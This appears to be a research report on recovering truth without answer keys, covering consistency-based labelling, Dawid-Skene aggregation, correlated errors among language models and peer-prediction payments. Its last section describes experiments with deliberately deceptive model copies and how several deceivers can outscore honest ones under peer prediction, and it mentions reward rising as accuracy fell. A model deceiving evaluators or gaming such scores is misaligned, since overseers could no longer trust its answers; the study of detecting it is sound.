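The result also depends on how hard a method optimises. Gibbs sampling at $\beta=1$ preserves the prior weights, so it would draw its labels from the truthful source about 1,000 times out of 1,001, however many items there were. About 80% of those labels would be correct. Raising $\beta$ brings sampling closer to maximising and gives predictability more weight. At $\beta=2$, popular belief becomes the more likely outcome above about 48 items, and this threshold falls towards 40 as $\beta$ grows further.

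Training experiments show a loosely similar pattern. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), models trained on their own majority answers at first improved as much as models trained on correct answers, but later their accuracy fell while their reward kept rising. The study attributes the early gains to questions where the model's confidence matched correctness, and the later fall in accuracy to that match breaking down. It didn't test whether the wrong answers were popular ones.

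### Why the prior nearly disappears under mutual predictability

ICM's score removes most of the advantage that the prior gives to truth. Suppose the search is considering the popular labeling. To score one label, the model reads all the rest, and if these make it clear that popular belief is the source, the prior weight cancels:

$$P(\ell_i\mid\text{all other labels})\approx\frac{w_k\,p_k^{\,n}}{w_k\,p_k^{\,n-1}}=p_k$$

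Summing the logarithms gives a mutual predictability of about $n\log_2p_k$, which does not include $w_k$. If the prompt suggests an expert but the labels are those of a typical person, ordinary coherence gives the first few labels lower scores because that source is unexpected. Mutual predictability avoids this penalty by scoring every label as if the source were already known.

The table compares the two scores, in bits, when truth and popular belief disagree on half of the items.

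| Items | Coherence of truth | Coherence of popular belief | Mutual predictability of truth | Mutual predictability of popular belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −6.4 | −11.4 | −6.4 | −1.5 |
| 40 | −12.9 | −12.9 | −12.9 | −3.0 |
| 100 | −32.2 | −17.4 | −32.2 | −7.4 |

With 20 items, truth scores 5 bits higher than popular belief on coherence and 5 bits lower on mutual predictability. Qiu and colleagues argue that the two scores nearly agree when further labels hardly change the model's predictions. In this example, popular belief's two scores differ by only 10 bits, however many items there are, but those 10 bits are truth's entire head start.

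The prior still matters if the sources disagree on very few items, because the other labels may then not reveal which source is speaking. Otherwise truth has the highest mutual predictability only if

$$p_{\text{truth}}>p_{\text{belief}}$$

If predictability varies from item to item, the comparison is between the average logarithms.

But a search may not reach the highest score, because its result could depend on the order of the items. Suppose a method labels items in order and always takes the most likely label. It starts out following the truthful source. Each item on which the sources agree makes popular belief a little more probable, because popular belief predicts the shared label with more confidence. After 38 such items in a row, the method would give the popular answer to the next disputed item, which would make popular belief more probable still. A disputed item near the start would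 have the opposite effect, because labeling it correctly would divide the odds of popular belief by 16.

### When would truth be more predictable?

The true labeling should have the advantage on subjects where correct answers follow from each other and human errors are scattered. Arithmetic is the obvious example, and guessing an author's gender from a blog post may be another. Wen and colleagues found that ICM reached about 80% accuracy on the gender task, matching training on correct labels, while human annotators were 60% accurate. ICM therefore wasn't just reproducing those annotators' guesses, although nobody measured how well the model could have predicted them.

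Popular belief should score higher than the truth on questions where people make the same mistake and write it down often. No one has measured this case directly, but Canavan and colleagues found something similar with political leaning. They used LIAR, a set of claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each claim had a label for factual correctness and another for political stance, and the two were uncorrelated. Even when the prompt asked whether the claims were correct, the predictions of every method except ensembles of PCA probes matched political stance better than correctness.

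In terms of the simple model, the prompt may have raised the prior weight of factual correctness, but political stance was more predictable. Another, less interesting possibility is that Llama 3.1 8B didn't know whether many of the claims were true. Canavan and colleagues also didn't run ICM, and their closest substitute, bootstrapped prompting, made the same mistake.

### Where the assumptions fail

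The assumption that labels are independent given the source disadvantages truth the most. Facts often constrain each other, so a model that has seen many correct labels may be able to predict the rest. Suppose the truthful source's predictability is 0.8 for the first 50 items and 0.97 after that, while popular belief stays at 0.95. Popular belief is ahead by 2.4 bits after 50 items, but truth then gains 0.03 bits per item and retakes the lead at about item 131. This is the most optimistic version of Qiu and colleagues' reply, and it would favour models that reason well. But popular beliefs also support each other, so their predictability could rise too.

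The simple model also assumes that one source produces all the labels. Real people mix truth and error, and a source who knows a lot of biology but is wrong about bulls could score higher than both the expert and the typical person. Qiu and colleagues found some evidence that a search can settle on a single persona. They ran 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 12 science questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. The emotional style started on only a quarter of the questions but gradually spread to the science answers, until one about photosynthesis included the phrase "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The experiment measured style, not correctness. Qiu and colleagues also describe the setup as lightly cherry-picked, and two other setups gave less consistent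 results.

Finally, a language model only approximates the probability calculations in this section. Its predictions can depend on the order of the labels in the prompt, which violates the chain rule, and Qiu and colleagues say it is unclear how closely real models follow the rule. A model might also never become certain of the source, however many labels it reads, in which case the prior weight would still have some influence even under mutual predictability.

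Nobody has measured the prior weight or predictability of truth and popular belief in a real model. Predictability would be fairly easy to estimate on questions where the popular answer is wrong. A researcher could fill one prompt with correct labels and another with popular ones, and record how confidently the model continues each pattern.

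## When can a hidden truth be recovered from noisy labels alone?

We can't tell from the coherence of one model's labels whether they follow truth or popular belief. But statisticians have proved that, under certain conditions, the pattern of agreement among several labelers determines how accurate each of them is, even if nobody has the right answers. The problematic condition is that the labelers must make their mistakes independently.

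### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The standard method comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which sought to estimate how often errors enter patient records when the patient's true response is unavailable. The model gives each item a hidden true class and each labeler a confusion matrix, which lists how often that labeler gives each label to items of each class. For true-or-false statements, the matrix reduces to two accuracies, one on true statements and one on false ones.

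The model also assumes that labels are independent once the true class is fixed. If one person mislabels a false statement, the others are no more likely than usual to mislabel it. (It takes the labels at face value too, so it doesn't cover people who change their answers to earn more.)

Anyone who knew the true classes could find the accuracies by counting, and anyone who knew the accuracies could work out the most probable classes. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with neither and alternates between the two:

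1. Guess the classes, for example by majority vote.
2. Count how often each labeler agrees with the current guess, and treat the results as that labeler's accuracies.
3. Use these accuracies to recalculate the probability that each statement is true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, weighting each statement by its probability, until the numbers settle.

Step 3 is simple if true and false statements are equally common and labeler $i$ has the same accuracy $p_i$ on both. The odds that a statement is true are then

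$$\prod_{i\,:\,\text{label is true}}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\;\times\prod_{i\,:\,\text{label is false}}\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Ann labels a statement true, and the other two label it false. The odds that it is true are $9\times\tfrac14\times\tfrac37=0.96$, so Ben and Cal narrowly outvote Ann. If Cal's accuracy were only 0.6, the odds would be 1.5 and Ann would outvote them.

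A round of EM never makes the observed labels less probable under the model, but EM can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) calculate a good starting point directly from the labels and prove that EM then recovers every true class with high probability, given enough items and labelers. On real data, the starting point mattered less than using EM at all. When crowd workers identified bird species, majority voting got 24% of items wrong, EM started from the majority vote got 11% wrong, and EM with the calculated start got 10% wrong.

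### Why two labelers are too few

Two labelers can give a statement four combinations of true and false labels. The frequencies of these combinations add up to 1, so only three are independent. The model has five unknowns: the share of statements that are true, and each labeler's accuracy on true statements and on false ones. With three labelers, there are eight combinations, giving seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns.

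Matching the counts is not a proof. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, cite a model with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no labelers that has 14 unknowns and 15 numbers to fit them to, yet still has infinitely many solutions. Using an algebraic theorem by Joseph Kruskal, they show that $p$ yes-or-no labelers are enough for $r$ hidden classes if

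$$p\ge 2\lceil\log_2 r\rceil+1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Two classes need three labelers. The result holds for almost all values of the unknowns, with a few exceptions. One exception is a labeler who gives the same mix of labels to true and false statements. Such a person contributes nothing, so all three labelers have to be informative.

Even then, the data don't determine which class is which. Swapping "true" and "false" and changing every accuracy $p_i$ to $1-p_i$ produces exactly the same labels. CCS has the same ambiguity, and resolving it requires an outside assumption. In *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) suggest assuming that most labelers are better than chance. For the simplest version of their method, Zhang and colleagues assume only that labelers are better than chance on average.

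### Three labelers, worked through

A labeler's skill here is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so Ann's is $0.9-0.1=0.8$, Ben's is 0.6 and Cal's is 0.4. We again assume that true and false statements are equally common and that each labeler is equally accurate on both. Parisi and colleagues prove a lemma implying that, in this case, the correlation between two labelers is the product of their skills.

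| Pair | How often they agree | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 74% | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Ann and Cal | 66% | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| Ben and Cal | 62% | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |

A researcher who has only the labels can calculate the three correlations and work backwards. Multiplying Ann's two correlations gives her skill squared times the other two skills, and dividing by the correlation between Ben and Cal removes those:

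$$s_{\text{Ann}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}}=\sqrt{0.64}=0.8$$

A skill of 0.8 means an accuracy of 0.9, which is the correct value. Ben's skill is then $0.48/0.8=0.6$ and Cal's is $0.32/0.8=0.4$. The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the three accuracies 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but we rule this out by assuming that most labelers beat chance.

If true and false statements are not equally common, the covariances shrink by an unknown factor, so they still rank the labelers but no longer give their accuracies. To recover the accuracies, Zhang and colleagues divide the labelers into three groups and also use how the labels of all three vary together. These three-way statistics form a tensor, a table with three dimensions, and splitting it into its components gives the confusion matrices.

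### The same labels with popular belief as the hidden class

Now suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal all follow popular belief, at the same rates as before. Ann gives the popular answer 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cal 70%, and each departs from it independently of the others. Popular belief is correct on 70% of the true statements and 70% of the false ones.

Nothing in the data changes. The correlations are still 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and the formula still gives Ann an accuracy of 0.9. But she is right only when she follows a correct popular belief or departs from a wrong one:

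$$0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.3=0.66$$

Ben's real accuracy is 0.62 and Cal's is 0.58. Every combination of labels is exactly as frequent as in the original example, so no method that uses only the labels could detect the difference. All three people are better than chance. The only assumption that fails is that their labels are independent given the truth, because a popular misconception makes all of them more likely to be wrong at the same time.

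Adding more people who follow popular belief makes the labels look more accurate than they are. A majority vote of the three matches popular belief 90% of the time and the truth 66% of the time. With enough followers of popular belief, the vote would match that belief almost perfectly but match the truth only 70% of the time, while the method would estimate the vote's accuracy at close to 100%.

Adding an expert may not help either. If Dee follows the truth with an accuracy of 0.95, her skill is 0.9, but her correlation with Ann is only $0.9\times0.4\times0.8=0.288$ because popular belief has a skill of 0.4. The four sets of labels still fit the model perfectly, but the method estimates Dee's accuracy at 0.68 and ranks her last, even though she is the only expert.

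Adding a second, equally good expert would at least make the problem detectable. The two experts would have a correlation of 0.81, while the model would predict $0.36\times0.36=0.13$. Explaining all the correlations would then take two lists of skills instead of one. Parisi and colleagues call a group of labelers who follow a target other than the truth a "cartel". In their simulations with 100 labelers, their method was still nearly perfect when 20 belonged to a cartel whose target was unrelated to the truth, but it failed when the cartel was too large. On questions where most people are wrong, the followers of popular belief are probably the larger group, so the method would treat the experts as the cartel.

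### Can a model allow for shared mistakes?

A model can allow for popular misconceptions by including popular belief as a second hidden variable alongside truth. Statements then fall into four classes: true and believed, true and disbelieved, false and believed, and false and disbelieved. Five yes-or-no labelers are enough by Allman and colleagues' formula, provided their errors are independent given both variables.

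But if all five labelers follow popular belief, they treat "true and believed" and "false and believed" statements alike. This is one of the exceptions to the result, because the data then depend only on the combined share of those two classes, not on the share of each. If some labelers do follow the truth, the method can find the four classes but can't name them. Someone still has to identify one of the two underlying distinctions as truth, for example by vouching for a particular expert.

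*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) adds a term for each pair of labelers that makes them more or less likely to give the same label, whatever the truth is. The model can then discount agreement between labelers who tend to make the same mistakes. Three labelers supply only seven numbers, and the independent model already uses them all, so the extra terms require more labelers or further assumptions. The extra terms also wouldn't help with Ann, Ben and Cal, whose labels are independent given popular belief. A model with popular belief in place of truth therefore fits their data with every extra term at zero.

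A more direct solution is to measure shared mistakes on items with known answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) do this in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* for language models that judge which of two replies is better. They find that the best voting rule depends on whether mistakes are shared by nearly all judges or concentrated in a small group, and that none of the fixed rules they tested was best in both cases. They therefore use trusted labels to choose the rule. On eight outside datasets about factual accuracy, this procedure chose plain majority voting every time, so the special rules may offer little benefit on ordinary data.

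### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models learn from similar text, so their errors are probably not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

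Later studies express the overlap as an effective number of independent labelers. If $n$ labelers have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, this number is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table compares these models with the judges in Hossain and colleagues' study.

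| Models | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three leading models were 91% to 93% accurate, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Part of this could come from wrong reference labels, because good judges will all disagree with a wrong label, and such cases make up a larger share of the apparent errors when judges make few real ones. The effective number doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be. Adding eight weaker or less similar models to these three raised it to 3.8 but lowered the accuracy of the majority vote from 93.3% to 91.5%.

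In Kohli's study, the models' failing on the same hard questions explained only a small part of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would achieve. Difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, accounted for 7% of the gap, or 14% with a finer measure. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

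However, Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators. A misconception shared by the models and most of the annotators would count as correct, so the shared errors in this study are answers on which the models disagreed with the majority of annotators. None of these studies measured how many shared errors are popular misconceptions, the kind of error that matters most for label-free methods.

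### What this means for pooling models or prompts

Pooling removes the errors that models make separately and keeps the ones they share. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves this for a simple case in which each model errs when an underlying score falls below a threshold, and any two models' scores have correlation $\rho$. If every model has accuracy $\alpha$, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

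$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

as the number of models grows, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. For models that are 80% accurate with a score correlation of 0.5, the limit is about 12%, however many models vote.

Voting can even do worse than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best model, though identifying that model would have required an answer key. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed many questions that some model answered correctly. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

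Dawid and Skene's method doesn't fix this. When Kohli applied it to the nine models, accuracy was 70.7%, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. On a second dataset it did slightly better than the vote, 89.5% to 88.7%. The method gives more weight to labelers who agree with the emerging consensus, so if the consensus contains shared errors, the models that share them gain influence.

Using several prompts with one model takes fewer resources than using several models, but the evidence is mixed on whether the resulting labels are independent. In Hossain and colleagues' group of small models, on one dataset the errors of one model under two prompts were slightly less correlated than the errors of different models, and on another they were clearly more correlated. Using different prompts can average out mistakes caused by the wording, but it can't be expected to remove a false belief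 that the model learned from its training text and applies under every prompt.

*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that, on three sets of medical questions, 13% to 22% of the answers on which all eight candidates agreed were wrong. On a much harder set, 79% were wrong. An instruction to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746 unanimous answers. Retrieved evidence against the answer was more effective, overturning 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and only 3% to 6% of the right ones.

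Pooling works much better on some mathematical problems. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement between different models to choose among 12 solutions written by one strong model. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, was 56.7%, compared with 36.7% for choosing the strong model's most frequent answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so models that make unrelated mistakes rarely arrive at the same wrong answer. But models that are wrong about a true-or-false statement always agree with each other, because there is only one wrong label.

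## Can agents be paid for truth when nobody can check it?

Labelers who earn money for their answers may report whatever pays best. Peer prediction uses other people's reports, instead of an answer key, to set payments intended to make honesty pay best. Researchers developed it for uses such as product reviews and crowdsourced work. Some now use it to train language models, which also learn to give whatever answers score well.

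### Paying for a good prediction

The obvious payment, a reward for agreeing with someone else, fails because it can reward false reports. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) give an example in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. A product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time if it is good and 45% of the time if it is bad. A buyer who has a bad experience should conclude that the product is probably bad. But the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience, so a reward for agreement would lead the first buyer to report a good one.

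Miller and colleagues instead turn each report into a prediction about another buyer's report and pay for the quality of the prediction. One way to do this is to pay the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to what the other buyer actually reported. A report of a bad experience becomes a prediction of 54% good and 46% bad, and a report of a good one becomes 71% good and 29% bad. If the other buyer is honest, someone who had a bad experience can expect:

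$$\text{honest report: }0.54\ln0.54+0.46\ln0.46=-0.69$$
$$\text{false report: }0.54\ln0.71+0.46\ln0.29=-0.75$$

Adding a constant makes the payments positive without changing the incentives. Honesty pays more because the average score is highest when the prediction uses the probabilities the buyer believes. A false report makes the system predict with the wrong probabilities.

Honesty is therefore a strict Nash equilibrium, so each person loses by lying if everyone else is honest. But the system needs all the probabilities in the example, and the result doesn't cover what happens when the others are dishonest.

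### When everyone says "true"

In an uninformative equilibrium, the reports contain no information about the items, yet no agent can earn more by changing only its own reports. In the simplest case, two agents earn a point whenever they agree, and both always say "true", so they earn the point every time. If they judged the statements honestly, with independent accuracies of 0.8, they would agree only $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of the time, so they earn more by ignoring the statements, which also takes no effort.

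Miller and colleagues' payments have the same problem. If every buyer reports a good experience, each earns $\ln 0.71=-0.34$, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that all peer-prediction methods have uninformative equilibria. If nobody else's reports depend on the items, studying the items can't help anyone match those reports. They describe the experimental evidence as mixed, with participants reporting truthfully in some studies but colluding on uninformative answers in another.

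In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a way to stop constant answers from paying, for questions with two possible answers. Shnayder and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended it to questions with more. For item $j$, agent $i$ earns

$$\mathbb 1[r_{ij}=r_{i'j}]-\sum_s F_i(s)\,F_{i'}(s)$$

The first term is 1 if agents $i$ and $i'$ give the same answer to the item and 0 otherwise. $F_i(s)$ is how often agent $i$ gives answer $s$ on a separate set of items, so the sum is how often the two would agree if they were answering different questions. The table gives average payments when half the statements are true and popular belief accepts half of them.

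| What both agents do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across different items | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "true" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Judge honestly, with accuracy 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Report the opposite of their honest judgment | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Report popular belief, which each reads with accuracy 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.5 | 0.405 |

Shnayder and colleagues call the two-answer version strongly truthful because the honest equilibrium pays strictly more than any other. The fourth row is an exception, since reversing every answer changes neither kind of agreement and so pays the same. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) notes that the guarantee also assumes the judgments of every pair of agents are positively correlated.

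For questions with more than two answers, Shnayder and colleagues' Correlated Agreement method also rewards different answers that occur together more often than they would by chance, such as four stars from one film critic and five from another. The designer must know which pairs these are or estimate them from many reports. The guarantee is also weaker, because some dishonest strategies may pay as much as honesty. Still, no equilibrium pays more than honesty, and honesty pays strictly more than answering without looking at the items. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is strictly best if no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations with the other agent's answers. If four and five stars had the same pattern, a critic could report one for the other without being paid less.

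### Why popular belief can pay more than truth

Reporting popular belief (the last row of the table) pays more than twice as much as honest judgment. If two agents follow the same balanced target with skills $s_1$ and $s_2$ (the share of answers that match the target minus the share that don't), each earns $s_1s_2/2$ on average. This is $0.6^2/2=0.18$ for honest judgment and $0.9^2/2=0.405$ for popular belief. The payment depends on how reliably the agents follow a shared target, whether or not that target is the truth.

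An honest agent can't fix this alone. Suppose again that popular belief is correct on 70% of true statements and 70% of false ones, and that the agents' errors are independent. The table shows what one agent earns.

| | The other agent judges honestly | The other agent reports popular belief |
|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly | 0.18 | 0.108 |
| Report popular belief | 0.108 | 0.405 |

Each agent does best by doing what the others do, so reporting honest judgment and reporting popular belief are both equilibria. If the others are honest, an agent would earn more by switching to popular belief only if it were right on more than five sixths of the statements, which would also make it more accurate than the agent's own judgment. The payments therefore favour accuracy as long as the others are honest. But once the others report popular belief, the payments favour reporting it too, and everyone earns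 more than if all were honest.

### In what sense is truth-telling best?

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, explain these payment rules with a single idea: pay each agent for the information their report gives about another agent's report. The usual measure is the mutual information

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

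where $X$ and $Y$ are the two reports. It is zero if one report doesn't help to predict the other. Constant answers therefore earn nothing.

Honesty is best because processing information cannot add to it. If an agent has seen one signal about an item, any report based only on that signal has at most as much mutual information with a colleague's report as the signal itself. Lying at random or leaving out details can only reduce the payment. Kong and Schoenebeck use this to design rules under which truth-telling is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. The result requires a large number of questions but no prior knowledge of the probabilities. (Reversing all the answers is again an exception.)

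In the theorem, "truth-telling" means reporting one's own signal, and the alternatives are ways of distorting that signal. Popular belief is a second signal, so the theorem doesn't rule out that agents would be paid more for reporting it. In the example, honest judgments share 0.10 bits of information per question, while reports of popular belief share 0.55 bits.

### Cheap signals and spot checks

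Gao and colleagues prove that the problem of a second signal is unavoidable. Their example is students who grade each other's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort, but anyone can see its length and number of grammatical mistakes at a glance. Students could coordinate their grades on those features without judging the essay's quality.

Their theorem covers every payment rule that uses only the agents' reports and doesn't require knowing how the signals are distributed. For any such rule, there are situations in which honest reporting of the useful signal isn't the best equilibrium for everyone. The proof takes two signals that the rule could elicit. The payments don't depend on which signal is useful, so if one pays better, there is a situation in which that one is irrelevant and agents earn more by reporting it. If the useful signal also takes effort to observe, there are situations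 in which every agent strictly prefers to report the irrelevant one, even if both pay equally well, because doing so saves the effort.

A designer can get around this by having a trusted evaluator check some of the reports. Gao and colleagues compare paying for the unchecked reports by peer prediction with paying a flat amount for them. They prove that the flat amount never needs more checks than any of the general-purpose peer-prediction methods they knew of, even though peer prediction uses more information.

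The earlier example shows why. Suppose an honest judgment costs an agent 0.03 in effort, reporting popular belief costs nothing, and the trusted evaluator is always right. Paying for agreement with the evaluator in the same way as before, minus agreement across different items, gives 0.30 for an honest judgment and 0.18 for popular belief. With a flat payment for unchecked items, honesty is worth the effort if the share of items checked, $p$, satisfies

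$$0.12\,p\ge0.03$$

which means checking a quarter of the items. With peer prediction on the unchecked items, the honest equilibrium pays more than the popular one only if

$$0.30p+0.18(1-p)-0.03>0.18p+0.405(1-p)$$

This requires checking about 74% of the items, because the checks have to outweigh the money agents earn by agreeing on popular belief. A flat payment, by contrast, gives them no reason to coordinate.

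Gao and colleagues had already used a flat-payment system for peer grading and report that it worked well over three years of a large class. The evaluators can make random errors, but they have to be unbiased. If they share a popular misconception, the checks will reward it too. (Spot checks can also help choose among the features a label-free method finds.)

### The surprisingly popular answer

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, proposed in 2004, asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It pays them for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Gao and colleagues note that its guarantee requires an infinite number of participants, though later versions relax this requirement.

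Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the same two questions to find the correct answer. Their rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predict. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority, presumably because they knew the mistake was easy to make. On average, people therefore predicted a larger share of "yes" votes than there was, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

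The theory involves two possible worlds, one in which Philadelphia is the capital and one in which it isn't. Suppose 90% of people would vote yes in the first world and 60% in the second. People know these figures but not which world they live in, so each predicts a share of yes votes between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, because Philadelphia isn't the capital, so "yes" falls short of the predictions. In general, a vote for an answer is evidence for it, so the answer gets more votes in the world where it is correct. A prediction that averages over both worlds will therefore underestimate the correct answer's share.

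Prelec and colleagues also show that no method could identify the correct answer from votes and confidence alone, because their two model questions have identical votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
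| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct and surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

These figures come from the model, not the survey. The predictions provide information about how common an answer would be if it were false, which the labels from Ann, Ben and Cal lacked.

The proof for two answers makes strong assumptions:

- People's signals are independent once the correct answer is fixed.
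- Everyone knows how likely each signal is in each world, and everyone starts from the same probabilities for the two worlds.
- People update their beliefs perfectly, and there are infinitely many of them.
- At least some people vote for the wrong answer.

Some of these can fail without doing much harm. For example, people who predict only for the world they think more likely still, on average, underestimate the votes for the correct answer. People who find the prediction too hard and say 50% move the result towards an ordinary majority vote.

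Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It worked best on state capitals, where it made 48% fewer errors. It also helped with art prices. Professionals shown a $100,000 artwork had on average a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Because everyone expected high valuations to be rare, the rule lowered the share of votes needed for one from 50% to about 25%.

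On 80 trivia questions, the rule made only 14% fewer errors than the majority. The average predicted vote was between 40% and 60% for 81% of these questions, compared with 22% of questions in the other studies. Predictions this close to an even split rarely overturn a majority. Prelec and colleagues also warn that the rule finds the answer best supported by the evidence people have, and that answer may be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

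With more than two answers, several can get more votes than predicted. The extended rule then selects the answer chosen by the voters who would be least surprised by the correct answer. This can fail if those voters chose a different answer. In one counterexample, the voters most confident in the correct answer give it a 45% probability, but they vote for another answer, which they give 55%.

Fringe beliefs are a more serious problem for this report's question, because their supporters may know they are a minority but otherwise know nothing that other people don't. If 6% of people say the Moon landings were faked, and the average prediction is 4%, the rule would select "faked". The theory excludes this case by assuming that people disagree only because they have seen different evidence, and that they all interpret evidence the same way. Coherence, by contrast, works better against hoaxes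 than against common misconceptions.

The rule would work with language models only if their answers were separate from their predictions of other people's answers. If a model's answers are predictions of what people would say, the two will match and no answer will be surprisingly popular.

### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to train and evaluate language models. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer $A_t$, first alone and then after reading another participant's answer $A_s$. The participant who wrote $A_s$ earns

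$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t)$$

If the expert's probabilities are right, the average of this quantity is the mutual information in Kong and Schoenebeck's framework. ICM's mutual predictability has no equivalent of the second term, so it also rewards labels that the model would have predicted anyway.

One theorem states that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more, if all participants and experts start from the same probabilities. Another allows them to differ, provided there are many of both. It requires at least

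$$\frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\varepsilon}\log\left(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\varepsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\right)$$

participants and as many experts. $I_0$ limits how strongly one answer can predict another, $L_0$ limits how far the agents' starting probabilities differ, $\varepsilon$ is the most anyone can gain by lying, $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible answers and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If $I_0+L_0$ is 5, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $\delta$ is 0.05 and there are four possible answers, this comes to about 3,900 of each. Fewer might be enough, but the main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so its results don't follow from the theorem.

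That experiment used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. Qiu, Carroll and Allen first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. The answers came from four copies of the model, one of which was told to deceive. The expert, SmolLM-135M, was about 60 times smaller than the participants. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a model asked to judge the answers directly, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters.

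In evaluation, weak experts were often better than strong ones at scoring an honest copy of a model above a deceptive copy. A 360-million-parameter expert gave the honest copy of Qwen2.5-3B the higher score on 80% of questions, while Mistral-7B, as the expert for its own copies, did so on only 53%. Qiu, Carroll and Allen suggest that a strong expert can work out the answer alone and gains little from reading another one, while a weak expert depends on what it reads. The pattern is uneven, though, and with Qwen2.5-3B as the expert for Qwen2.5-7B, the honest copy scored higher on only 44% of questions.

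Deceptive participants can also outscore honest ones if there are enough of them. With four participants and Mistral-7B as the expert, one deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three scored better. With a smaller expert, honest participants usually still scored better when there were two deceivers, but results were mixed with three. Similarity between honest answers doesn't fully explain the results, because peer prediction also worked when the participants came from different model families.

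To see whether subtracting $\log P(A_t)$ can help the truth against a popular misconception, suppose the expert predicts that 90% of participants will give the popular answer and 10% the correct one. After reading a popular answer, it predicts 95% and 5%, and after reading a correct one, 45% and 55%. These invented figures give the following scores in bits.

| Answer being scored | Other participant is correct | Other participant gives the popular answer |
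|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.46 | −1.00 |
| Popular | −1.00 | +0.08 |

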